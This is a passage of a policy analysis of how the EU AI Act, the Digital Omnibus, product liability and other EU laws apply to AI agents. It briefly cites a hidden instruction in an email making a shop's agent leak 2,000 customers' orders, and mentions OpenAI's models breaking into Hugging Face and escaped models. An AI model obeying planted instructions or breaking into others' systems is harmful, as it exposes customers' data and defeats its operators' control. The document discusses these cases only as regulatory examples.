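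Empion, which makes recruitment software, had started risk analysis and testing early and called the requirements "by no means unfeasible". Tiplu, whose software falls under medical devices law, did not know who would audit it or which work it could safely postpone.

With the new date of August 2028, a company like Tiplu knows how long it can wait but still does not know what an auditor will ask for. A company like Empion has already paid for work that its competitors can now put off for another 16 months. Some of that work will still be useful, because testing improves the product and customers may ask for proof of testing. But Empion is unlikely to be compensated for the rest, because the Court of Justice does not generally let businesses rely on legislation staying the same.

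The delay also enlarges the exemption for systems already on sale. A hiring agent that first reaches the market in November 2027 now qualifies, but under the old date it would have had to comply from the start. Companies that waited to comply gain the most, which gives others a reason to wait next time.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. This seems right about the content of the duties, which remain as vague as they were before the delay. But a fixed date still helps a company plan its budget, provided the company believes that legislators will not move the date again.

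### Which other laws apply

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, look up their orders and pay refunds. Nannini and colleagues show that the laws covering such an agent depend mostly on what it does and where it does it:

| Law | When it applies to the shop's agent | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency duties | Whenever it talks to customers | They must know that they are dealing with an AI system |
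| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whenever it reads customers' messages or orders | These contain personal data |
| Digital Services Act | If it operates on an online platform, such as a marketplace | Platforms have duties concerning content and transparency |
| Cyber Resilience Act | If it is part of an app or connected device sold in the EU | Makers must secure such products and fix their vulnerabilities |
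| AI Act, high-risk duties | If it assesses whether a customer can pay in instalments | Annex III covers creditworthiness |

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, finds that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted on its own but that together they are very complex. For instance, some users of high-risk systems must assess effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and effects on data protection under the GDPR, with different procedures and supervisors for each.

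If a hidden instruction in an email makes the shop's agent reveal 2,000 customers' orders, the shop normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the attacker exploited a vulnerability in the shop's app, the app's maker must also send an early warning within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026. Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act may require a third report if the agent also assesses credit. The software company SAP complained to Hacker and colleagues that companies would often have to report the same incident under several laws.

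Much of this is duplication rather than uncertainty, because the shop can find out exactly which reports it owes. The online bank N26 also describes duplication, estimating that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 per cent with German banking rules. Repeating similar work is expensive, but a bank that already follows those rules can predict fairly well what the AI Act will require.

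Conflicts between laws are worse for legal certainty. To check whether an agent discriminates, a company may need data on characteristics such as ethnic origin, which the GDPR restricts. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called this a "compliance dilemma". The Digital Omnibus has since resolved part of it. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, and the new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and must delete it afterwards. Under these conditions, the shop could check whether its agent refuses refunds more often to one ethnic group.

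Overlap between laws is a larger question for ChatGPT. Its classification as a very large online search engine in August 2026 means OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to society and undergo independent audits under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus makes those assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining such an AI system, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Officials can use information from one procedure in the other only if the company agrees. They must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

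This arrangement gives OpenAI a clear order of procedure and some protection against being punished twice, but it does not guarantee that a risk assessment that satisfies one law will satisfy the other. It is also unclear how far duties written for a search engine apply to an agent that finds a hotel and then books it.

### What a person harmed can claim

The AI Act's fines go to public budgets, so a person harmed by an agent has to seek compensation under other laws. EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products since 1985, and legislators updated the rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The revised Product Liability Directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law.

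The revised directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. That is hard when the evidence is in a company's logs, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.
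- The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The company can still try to disprove each presumption. It also remains liable for defects that arise after sale through updates or learning under its control, which suits agents much better than the old rules did. It cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability to victims.

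The directive covers only some of the harm that agents can do:

| The agent's error | Does the directive cover it? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| It switches off a frail person's heating, and the person falls ill | Yes, if the agent was defective | Negligence law |
| It deletes a family's photographs | Yes, at least for the cost of recovering them | Contract law |
| It books the wrong flight, and the customer loses €400 | No, because the loss is purely financial | Contract law |
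| It ranks a job applicant lower because of ethnic origin | No, because the directive does not cover discrimination | Equality law |
| It deletes a company's customer records | No, because only individuals can claim | Contract or negligence law |

Harmful advice is a borderline case. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive likewise excludes information as such. A provider could rely on this if its chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of medicine. A claimant could reply that a newspaper only carries the advice, while the software produces it, so the defect is in the software. That seems the better argument, but no court appears to have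 settled the question.

Postponing the high-risk duties also affects victims. Once those duties apply, a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could entitle a victim to a presumption that the agent was defective. Until then, victims cannot rely on such a breach, even if the agent would plainly have failed the requirements. Victims of an agent that is not high-risk will not be able to rely on the requirements even after the duties apply.

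### The withdrawn directive and the dispute over reviving it

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sue under national law and must prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output, as long as that was reasonably likely.

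Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would have covered discrimination and purely financial losses wherever national law allows compensation for them, and companies could have used it too. But it would not have created a new right to compensation. The job applicant would still have had to show that the agent's provider was at fault, for example by failing to test for bias, and that the ranking caused them a loss.

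EU equality law already helps the applicant by requiring the employer to disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it. But an applicant who only knows that the agent ranked them 73rd may have no such facts, so disclosure would probably have been the most useful part of the withdrawn directive in this case.

The European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the majority that supports the Commission's president. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes "we hold the manufacturer liable". She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the Swedish centre-right, answered that the AI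 Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which do not apply yet.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover some of the same issues. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that month that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

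Kai Zenner, who advises the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, disagrees with Kokalari, who is also on the centre-right. In an article for the think tank CEPA, he argues that victims cannot get the logs and model documentation they need, and that large AI companies use contracts to shift risk onto the small businesses that build on their models. He also thinks that 27 different national systems create uncertainty that only large companies can cope with. A common regime would let companies price the risk and insure against it.

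The point about access to evidence is convincing for claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The point about contracts is partly right. Under that directive, a model company cannot exclude its liability to an injured person, but it can often make a start-up agree to reimburse it. The argument about 27 national systems does not support reviving the withdrawn directive, which left the definitions of fault and damage to national law. A single regime would need a much more ambitious proposal, and governments that rejected the modest one seem unlikely to accept that soon.

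Van Sparrentak's comparison with a charger is less persuasive for physical injuries, because software makers will now have much the same liability as charger makers. It is also hard to see how Kokalari's rulebook would compensate a rejected job applicant. The proposal to cover testing addresses a different gap. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive against OpenAI, because companies cannot claim under it and manufacturers are not liable for products they never put on the market or into service. The withdrawn directive might have made negligence easier to prove, but Hugging Face would still have had to show that OpenAI breached a duty of care.

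## What can be changed without amending the Act

Changing the AI Act's articles or passing a new liability law would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the national governments. But the Act leaves many details to guidelines, standards, a code of practice and further decisions by the Commission. These could address some of the difficulties with agents.

### Guidelines

The Commission adopts guidelines without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Under Article 96, the guidelines must cover the technical requirements for high-risk systems, responsibility along the supply chain and the meaning of substantial modification, among other subjects. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added the duties of deployers to this list, so the Commission must now also explain what an employer has to do when it uses a high-risk agent.

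Issuing guidelines can take longer than amending the Act. The guidelines on high-risk classification were due in February 2026 and are still a draft ten months later, whereas the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

Guidelines do not bind courts. In *Expedia* (2012), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a Commission notice did not bind national authorities or courts. But the Court does not let the Commission depart from its own published guidelines without good reasons. Guidelines on agents would therefore have the most effect where the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises, as it does for an agent for office work sold by the company that trained the model.

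The Commission can use guidelines to choose between readings that the text allows, but not to add a condition that legislators left out. A rule that exclusions count only where reasonable safeguards support them could therefore be challenged in court. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, and national courts usually wait more than a year for the Court of Justice to answer a question they refer, so companies are unlikely to have a final ruling before 2029.

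### Standards and common specifications

Harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC take longer to produce than guidelines. The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, and the first citation took effect in October 2026. Unlike guidelines, cited standards give providers that follow them a presumption of conformity, which a court would take as its starting point.

Standards suit technical questions that the Act leaves open, such as how to measure the accuracy of an agent that does many kinds of work. They cannot put an agent in the high-risk category or move a duty from one company to another.

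Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute for missing standards. It does so through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of national officials votes first. The Commission must already have asked the standards bodies for a standard. It can then act if they refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable, such as a standard that does not sufficiently address fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable time. A provider may depart from the specifications only if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

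That ground could be useful for hiring agents. The standard setters doubted that they had the authority to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, and the Commission has a better claim to that authority. Industry would probably object, though. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a similar dispute over other product laws. Businesses wanted industry to keep control of standard-setting. Under the compromise that negotiators reached on 9 June 2026, the Commission may adopt common specifications without first asking for a standard only as "a measure of last resort", and the power expires after 48 months.

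### The Code of Practice

The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code of Practice for GPAI models at any time. The first version took a little over nine months to write. A revised Code could cover agents in much more detail, but it would still be voluntary, would not bind courts and would apply only to model providers.

Until July 2026, the Commission could also approve the Code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. That might have extended its provisions to companies that declined to sign, such as Meta. The European Parliament and Council removed this power, explaining in Recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

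Article 56(9), which legislators did not change, gives the Commission a stronger power. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can adopt common rules for model providers by implementing act, and those rules would bind Meta as well as Google. The Commission must evaluate the Code regularly, so the Office could arguably find later that the Code had become inadequate for agents. Companies that had followed the Code in good faith would resent having binding rules imposed on them, and might accept a revised Code to avoid that.

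### Delegated acts

A delegated act is a Commission measure that supplements a law or amends its "non-essential" parts. It binds companies and courts unless the Court of Justice annuls it. Under the AI Act's amended Article 97, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can therefore have up to six months to object after the Commission sends them the act, in addition to the time needed for drafting and consultation.

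Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III on two conditions. The systems must be intended for one of the eight areas already listed, and their risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already there. Autonomy counts when the Commission weighs the risk, but it does not open a new area. Three agents show how far the power extends:

- An agent that pays bills from a customer's bank account might qualify, since one area covers access to essential private services.
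- The coding agent that installs security updates might qualify if it is intended for the computers that run a water supply, because critical infrastructure is another area. It would not qualify for ordinary office laptops.
- An agent that organises conferences falls in none of the areas, however much freedom it has.

The Commission therefore cannot use Article 7 to create a category for agents as such. Any use it added would also depend on the system's intended purpose, as the existing ones do, so a provider could exclude that use in its terms.

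Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models and to add benchmarks. It could, for instance, add a test of the longest task a model can complete without help. This might catch a fairly small model that becomes very capable with tools. But the duties would still fall only on the company that trained the model.

Two less prominent powers may matter more in practice. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can require outside assessment for Annex III systems that providers may now assess themselves, including AI agents used in hiring. It must consider whether there are enough notified bodies. Outside assessment would address much of the concern that a provider may approve its own agent in good faith but wrongly. Under Article 53(6), the Commission can update the list of information that model companies must give firms that build on their models. For example,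 it could add known failures in long tasks, which agent companies would otherwise have to discover themselves.

The delegated powers that the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in 2026 do less for agents. One lets the Commission reduce duties for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal protection. Another lets it revise the list of codes that shows which technologies a notified body may assess. The Commission could give agents their own code instead of having them share one with other emerging technologies, but a code imposes no duties on the companies that build agents.

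### Which problems these instruments can fix

| Problem | Instrument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of high-risk uses by disclaimer | Guidelines | Partly fixable | The Commission can ask for exclusions that work, but a court may look only at the provider's documents |
| Accuracy metrics | Standards or common specifications | Fixable by soft means | Article 15 leaves the choice of metric open |
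| Oversight of long tasks | Standards and guidelines | Fixable by soft means | Article 14 does not require approval of every step, so a standard can specify which actions must wait |
| Drift | Guidelines on modification and monitoring | Partly fixable | Guidelines can recommend repeated tests, but a new assessment still requires a change to the system |
| Missing duties for builders of agents below high-risk | Delegated acts and voluntary codes of conduct | Needs an amendment | Article 7 is limited to the listed areas, and codes of conduct bind nobody |
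| Testing of a model that later goes on sale | Code of Practice and guidelines | Partly fixable | They can cover risks during testing, but cannot settle when the legal duties begin |
| Testing of a model that never goes on sale | None | Needs an amendment | Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, unless the Court of Justice reads it narrowly |

This section calls a difficulty "fixable" if the Act's wording does not prevent a fix. Some difficulties would remain under any wording, because neither a standard nor an amendment can make a manager read what an agent submits for approval.

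The codes of conduct in the table are separate from the Code of Practice. Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states encourage providers of systems that are not high-risk to apply some of the high-risk requirements voluntarily. The firm behind the coding agent could promise to test its update checker, and its customers could require this in their contracts. That would give some protection to large companies with good lawyers, but much less to people who are affected by the agent and have no contract with anyone.

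### Work under way on agents

The European Commission says that the AI Office is monitoring agents and will consider strategies for their risks "if need be". The Office has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one part on the safety and security of agents. The Commission must consult the Advisory Forum when it prepares a request for standards or drafts common specifications, and it says that members of the Forum discussed agents in small groups in November.

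Another possible source of evidence is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The amended Article 57 allows the AI Office to set one up for the systems it supervises, and the European Commission had planned an EU-level sandbox from 2028. A company developing AI agents could use the sandbox to learn which forms of oversight an authority would accept before the company had a product to defend.

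Outside researchers have more specific plans. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards for high-risk systems to answer three questions about agents:

- how people can oversee an agent that works autonomously;
- how an agent should manage personal data that it keeps collecting in different settings;
- how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks.

This proposal dates from 5 May 2026, 23 days before the draft standard on oversight went out for public enquiry. Detailed rules on agents may therefore be more realistic in a later edition of the standard.

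For the most capable models, Gardhouse and Oueslati prefer guidance from the AI Office, since the duties on companies that provide those models already apply. They want the Office to explain which uses of its model in agents a company must foresee, what adequate protection against loss of control looks like, and who deals with risks that arise only when agents interact. Article 55 is broad enough for the Office to answer the first two questions in detail, but it can answer the third only in part. It can explain what a model company should do about such interactions, but it cannot impose a duty on an agent company that has none under the Act.

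Faroldi recommends starting with an independent study of whether Article 9 can work for agents already on the market. This is the cheapest of the proposals, and it could show where the criticism of product-style risk assessment holds. Faroldi also wants standards to include a separate method for agents, based on the probability that they break set constraints, "alongside or in place of" the method based on intended purpose. The present text seems to allow adding the new method but not substituting it for the existing one, because Article 9 itself ties the analysis to intended purpose, and a standard cannot replace the requirement it is meant to support.

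Faroldi recommends revising the Code to distinguish safeguards for agents from those for models that only answer questions, and to encourage designs that let an agent recognise legal norms and act on them. The AI Office could include a provision on such designs, but would have trouble checking compliance, since an agent may follow a rule in tests without having internalised it. The last recommendation is to study what the law would need if agents became too general for product regulation, including compulsory insurance and backup liability for developers. The study could be done without amending the Act, but compulsory insurance would need new legislation.

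### The reviews in Article 112

The Act also obliges the Commission to examine regularly whether the text still works. The main deadlines, on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, are:

- **Every year:** whether to amend the list of high-risk uses or the prohibitions.
- **By 2 August 2028:** whether Annex III needs new or wider areas, whether more systems need transparency duties, whether supervision works, and whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.
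- **By 2 August 2029:** a report on the whole Act, including the possible need for an EU agency.
- **By 2 August 2031:** an assessment of enforcement.

If the Commission concludes in its 2028 review that Annex III needs an area for agents, it will still have to propose an amendment. Article 112 treats new areas as a matter for amendment, which confirms the narrow reading of Article 7.

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 but did not change the review dates. By August 2028, the duties for Annex III systems will have applied for only eight months, and those for AI in regulated products will start on the day the first reports are due. There will therefore be little evidence for the 2028 reports on how the rules work for high-risk agents. The reports could cover the AI Office in more depth, since it will have had enforcement powers over GPAI models for two years.

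The Commission does not have to wait for any of these dates. It proposed the Digital Omnibus outside this timetable, and its *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification* reports that Virkkunen intends further "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation.

### The European Product Act

The Commission also plans to revise the product-safety framework on which the AI Act is modelled. According to Ashton, the planned European Product Act groups reviews of the NLF, the Market Surveillance Regulation and the Standardisation Regulation. The Commission had scheduled the proposals for the third quarter of 2026. *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) then gave 6 October as the planned release date. The law firm MAAK notes that a proposal on standardisation has followed. Any proposal still has to pass Parliament and the Council,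 so the NLF of 2008 and 2019 continues to apply.

The plans are mostly about cheap goods ordered online. Some 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reports that the draft includes liability for online marketplaces, a fee to fund market surveillance and more centralised enforcement. *Towards the EU Product Act*, a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists six demands, none of which concerns AI specifically.

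The three reviews would affect the AI Act in different ways. The NLF decision of 2008 is mainly a set of model provisions that legislators copy into product laws. The AI Act has its own definitions of "placing on the market" and "substantial modification", so new model wording would not change them. The Market Surveillance Regulation, by contrast, applies directly to AI systems and gives the AI Office many of its powers over them, so a revision could strengthen or weaken those powers without amending the AI Act. The Standardisation Regulation likewise governs how the Commission requests AI standards.

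The Product Act may matter most for agents through its effect on standardisation. Ashton reports that Orgalim, which represents technology industries, wants binding deadlines of 9 to 12 months for standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, would replace the present system with a permanent, independent body inside the Commission that could also assess standards against fundamental rights. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants an early check to keep political issues out of standards committees. Though very different, the ANEC and BusinessEurope proposals would both affect who decides how much discrimination risk in a hiring agent is acceptable.

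The Commission's 2022 evaluation of the NLF also found that the framework concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market, although a repaired or recycled product may need checking again later. The same problem arises with agents that acquire new tools and memories. A general rule for products that change after sale could be a useful model for these agents, but legislators would still have to write it into the AI Act.

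## The arguments for and against reopening the Act

Some of the AI Act's difficulties with agents will remain unless legislators amend it. Among those who want it amended, some would add duties for agents and others would remove much of what the Act already contains. A third group would leave the Act alone and pass other laws alongside it.

### Who wants what

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting of the Commission's 2021 proposal and later left the Commission. In *EU AI Act*, slides for a talk in Switzerland, Mazzini (2025) describes that proposal as "99% product legislation" plus a few simple rules. In his account, the problems came later, when legislators added vague rules on GPAI models, left the essential details to a code of practice and created more than 70 follow-up tasks.

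Mazzini went further in a September 2025 newspaper interview, advising the EU to "stop it and undo what already applies", or else to change the Act substantially. He also said the EU should have closed specific legal gaps instead of passing one big law. Silicon Continent's blog post *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes the interview.

Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, an article for the think tank ECIPE, replies that the model rules are only part of the problem. He also objects to the Act's basic legal concepts and doubts that a law about one technology can put rights into practice. He would cancel the Act and write a better one, after reviewing all the EU's digital laws together. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness helped start the EU's simplification drive, asked for less. According to Silicon Continent, he wanted to suspend the high-risk rules until their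 drawbacks were clearer, and to judge models after release by "demonstrated risks". That would reverse the order in product-safety law, which requires checks before sale.

Critics who worry about agents often propose much smaller changes than their criticism suggests. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the Act "was not written with agents in mind", but they propose only standards and guidance.

| Critic | Main request | Does it need an amendment? |
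|---|---|---|
| Gardhouse and Oueslati | Standards for high-risk agents, guidance from the AI Office | No |
| Faroldi | A study of Article 9, a separate risk method for agents, a revised Code | Mostly no |
| Hacker and Holweg | Possible duties for whoever assembles a general-purpose agent | Yes |
| Meyers and colleagues | Duties to share information about incidents along the supply chain | Yes |
| Mazzini | Undo the Act or change it substantially | Yes |
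| Erixon | Cancel the Act and replace it | Yes |
| Zenner and van Sparrentak | A law on liability for AI | No, a separate law |

### What happened when the EU reopened the Act

According to Lewis Silkin, the Digital Omnibus was the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Commission sent its proposal to the European Parliament and Council in November 2025. It called the amendments "technical in nature", carried out no impact assessment, and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It also said the changes would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates or the substantive requirements for them. New duties for agents would have changed one or the other, so they fell outside the proposal's stated limits.

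The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Council largely kept the proposal but chose fixed dates and added bans on generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It also restored a simplified duty to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk class.

Parliament adopted its own position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament too wanted to ban "nudifier" apps, which produce intimate images of real people. Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* quotes a draft that exempted systems with "effective security measures" against such images.

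Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament's committees approved it by 93 votes to 4 on 2 June, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports. The full Parliament passed the amended version of the European Commission's proposal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

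| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | Tied to the readiness of standards and guidance | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Registering systems exempted from the high-risk class | Abolished | Kept |
| Nudifier apps and child sexual abuse material | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | No change to machinery law | Most of the Act no longer applies directly |
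| Supervision by the AI Office | Extended to many systems built on GPAI models | Extended, with more exceptions for national authorities |
| Agents | No specific duties | No specific duties |

The machinery change can be traced to the negotiations. The title of the Commission's proposal listed two regulations to amend, and the final title, given in full in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), adds the machinery regulation.

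The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, whereas the original Act took 1,198. In autumn 2025, Silicon Continent argued that the EU had no mechanism to encourage self-correction, which now looks too pessimistic. But legislators were rushing to finish before the original high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. An amendment that only added duties for agents would have no such deadline.

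Most of the changes gave companies more time or less to do. The new bans are the main exception, and they show that a law meant to simplify the rules can also tighten them. Legislators probably found it easier to tighten the rules for nudifier apps than they would for agents, because the apps' harm is obvious and hardly any company will defend them in public.

They also had the chance to address agents. CIPL's *Recommendations on the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, a March 2026 report from a company-funded think tank, mentions a debate at the time about defining "Agentic AI" in the Act, but the final law contains no such definition.

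The result was not very popular. Between March and June, support in Parliament fell by 146 votes and abstentions rose by 151, although only 12 more members voted against. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

One case is weak evidence for how a reopening about agents would go. The Commission chose simplification as the theme, and only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind. If it had proposed rules for agents instead, the negotiators would have spent their time on different questions. The final votes also came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so they don't show what Parliament would accept now. No one knows yet how well the amended high-risk rules will work, because they don't apply until December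 2027.

### The case for reopening

People who want new duties for agents need to establish four claims:

1. The mismatch lies in the Act's wording, and not only in how people read it.
2. Guidelines, standards and codes cannot cure it.
3. Legislators would produce a better text.
4. The improvement would be worth the delay and uncertainty.

Defenders of the Act can answer the first claim by pointing to its open wording. Article 9 covers only foreseeable misuse, Article 14 allows oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", and several supposed gaps are smaller on a careful reading. For example, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned in November 2025 that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to MLex. But the definition depends partly on autonomy, so a mismatch there seems unlikely.

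But open wording helps only with what the duties require, not with which systems they apply to. The coding agent that updates a million laptops isn't high-risk on any plausible reading of Annex III, and a generous reading of Article 9 wouldn't change that. The first claim is therefore right about the Act's scope but mostly wrong about its technical requirements.

The second claim faces the objection that nobody has really tried the softer instruments yet. The guidelines on high-risk classification are still a draft, the standard on human oversight is unfinished, and the AI Office has not revised the Code of Practice. More guidance is on the way too. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission promised the European Parliament and Council that it would work "with priority" on guidance about the research exemptions in Article 2, which are at the centre of the dispute over models in testing.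 (Its examples came from medicines and medical devices, so it was probably not thinking of escaped models.)

Waiting for the Commission's guidelines makes sense where they might work, but less so for builders of agents below the high-risk level and for models that never go on sale. The Act contains no duties for either, and the Commission cannot create them through guidelines. Supporters of reopening can therefore argue for closing these two gaps now, without first showing that the guidelines have failed.

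The third claim is the hardest to defend. A majority could favour reopening the Act without agreeing on how to change it. Suppose that, out of 100 legislators, 30 want duties for agents, 30 want fewer rules and 40 want to leave the Act alone. Sixty would vote to reopen it, but a text that only added the duties or only cut rules would lose by 30 to 70. To pass anything, the first two groups would have to bargain, and each might have to accept much that it opposed.

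Mazzini blames the faults in the Act's rules for general-purpose models on the "enormous time pressure" that followed ChatGPT and on fears of catastrophe, as Silicon Continent recounts. Another danger of reopening the Act now is that legislators would be working in a similar mood, after a year of break-ins by AI models.

Supporters can reply that a good amendment could be short. The nudifier ban is a useful precedent because it covers foreseeable outcomes as well as the stated purpose. In March, CIPL objected that broad provisions could catch ordinary photo-editing software, and asked for a clearer line between general tools and systems designed or marketed for abuse. The final wording partly meets that objection by exempting providers of general tools who take adequate measures against such abuse. So legislators can write a workable rule for a general-purpose product, at least when they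 agree on the harm they want to prevent, which they have not yet done for agents.

The fourth claim depends on timing. If the Commission proposed an amendment on 1 January 2027 and legislators matched the pace of the Omnibus, the new text would enter into force on about 8 September 2027, 85 days before the high-risk duties start. At the pace of the original Act, it would enter into force in April 2030. CIPL's workshop participants thought companies would need at least 12 months to adapt complex products to finished standards, and most thought six months unrealistic. A broad reopening would therefore either give companies too little time or require another postponement, and companies that had prepared early would lose out again.

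A narrow amendment would do much less damage. The firm behind the coding agent has no high-risk duties to prepare for, so a new duty with its own starting date would not disrupt any work it has already done. Legislators could also leave the December 2027 date alone. But they might not manage to keep the amendment narrow, because once it is proposed, others will try to add their own requests.

The argument supports a short amendment on the two gaps that guidance cannot close fairly well. It supports a general rewrite much less well, and it does not support cutting the Act back, which would need a separate argument that the burden on companies outweighs the protection. Erixon weakens that argument by conceding, as a "hunch", that changing the AI Act alone would do little for technology or the economy. He also points out that a pause improves nothing by itself. Raposo, who thinks the Act over-regulates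 high-risk systems, similarly calls the Omnibus a missed opportunity to fix the law.

### The case for working within the text

Opponents of reopening the Act also make four arguments: its wording is technologically neutral, the rules have already adapted to new technology, the authorities have the powers they need, and renegotiating the text could weaken existing safeguards.

*Technological neutrality* means that a law states duties without tying them to a particular technology. CIPL gives three reasons for keeping the Act neutral about agents. First, the definition of an AI system already covers agents, because it includes decisions and a system that acts must in some sense decide. Second, a new category would overlap with the old ones, so a developer might have to assess one product as a model, an agent and an AI system. Third, a definition based on today's agents could soon be out of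 date, and might suggest that the Act does not cover later systems.

The overlap between the Act's categories is a good argument against adding another. An office assistant can already fall into several at once, and a new category would add work without necessarily making anyone safer.

The first reason doesn't settle whether the Act's rules suit agents, which is the real dispute, since hardly anyone doubts that the Act covers them. Neutral wording can hide assumptions about the product. "Intended purpose" names no technology, but it assumes that the maker can say what the product is for. "Placing on the market" assumes that a product does little harm before it is sold. The definition of substantial modification assumes that a product behaves differently only after someone or something changes it. A general agent fits none of these assumptions very well, whereas a lift fits them all.

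Legislators could correct such an assumption without defining agents. For example, they could require an assessment of any AI system that can change thousands of other people's devices without human approval. That rule would cover the coding agent but not an agent that only books meeting rooms, and it would still apply if developers stopped using the word "agent". CIPL accepts new technology-specific definitions where they are "demonstrably necessary to address clearly distinct risk profiles", so its disagreement with the critics is partly about whether the evidence shows that agents have such a profile.

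Uuk defends the Act by pointing to its record of adapting. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, warned in August 2021 that the proposal had no way of dealing with general-purpose AI. In November, Slovenia, which was then chairing the Council, suggested treating it separately, and France developed the idea in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. This led to the Act's separate rules for GPAI models.

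This history shows that ChatGPT did not take legislators entirely by surprise, contrary to the common story. But they did nearly all of their adapting while the text was still under negotiation. The history therefore shows that EU legislators can rewrite a law when technology changes, which supports reopening the Act at least as much as leaving it alone. The Code of Practice, which can change without another vote, is better evidence for leaving the text alone, although it applies only to model companies. Uuk also concedes that nobody can judge the framework until the Commission has used its enforcement powers.

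The Commission is more confident. In September, a spokesperson said the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares reports that the spokesperson was responding to a question about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of the most advanced AI, not assessing the Act as a whole. On 9 October, Virkkunen rejected technology companies' claims that the rules were already outdated. She said legislators had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report.

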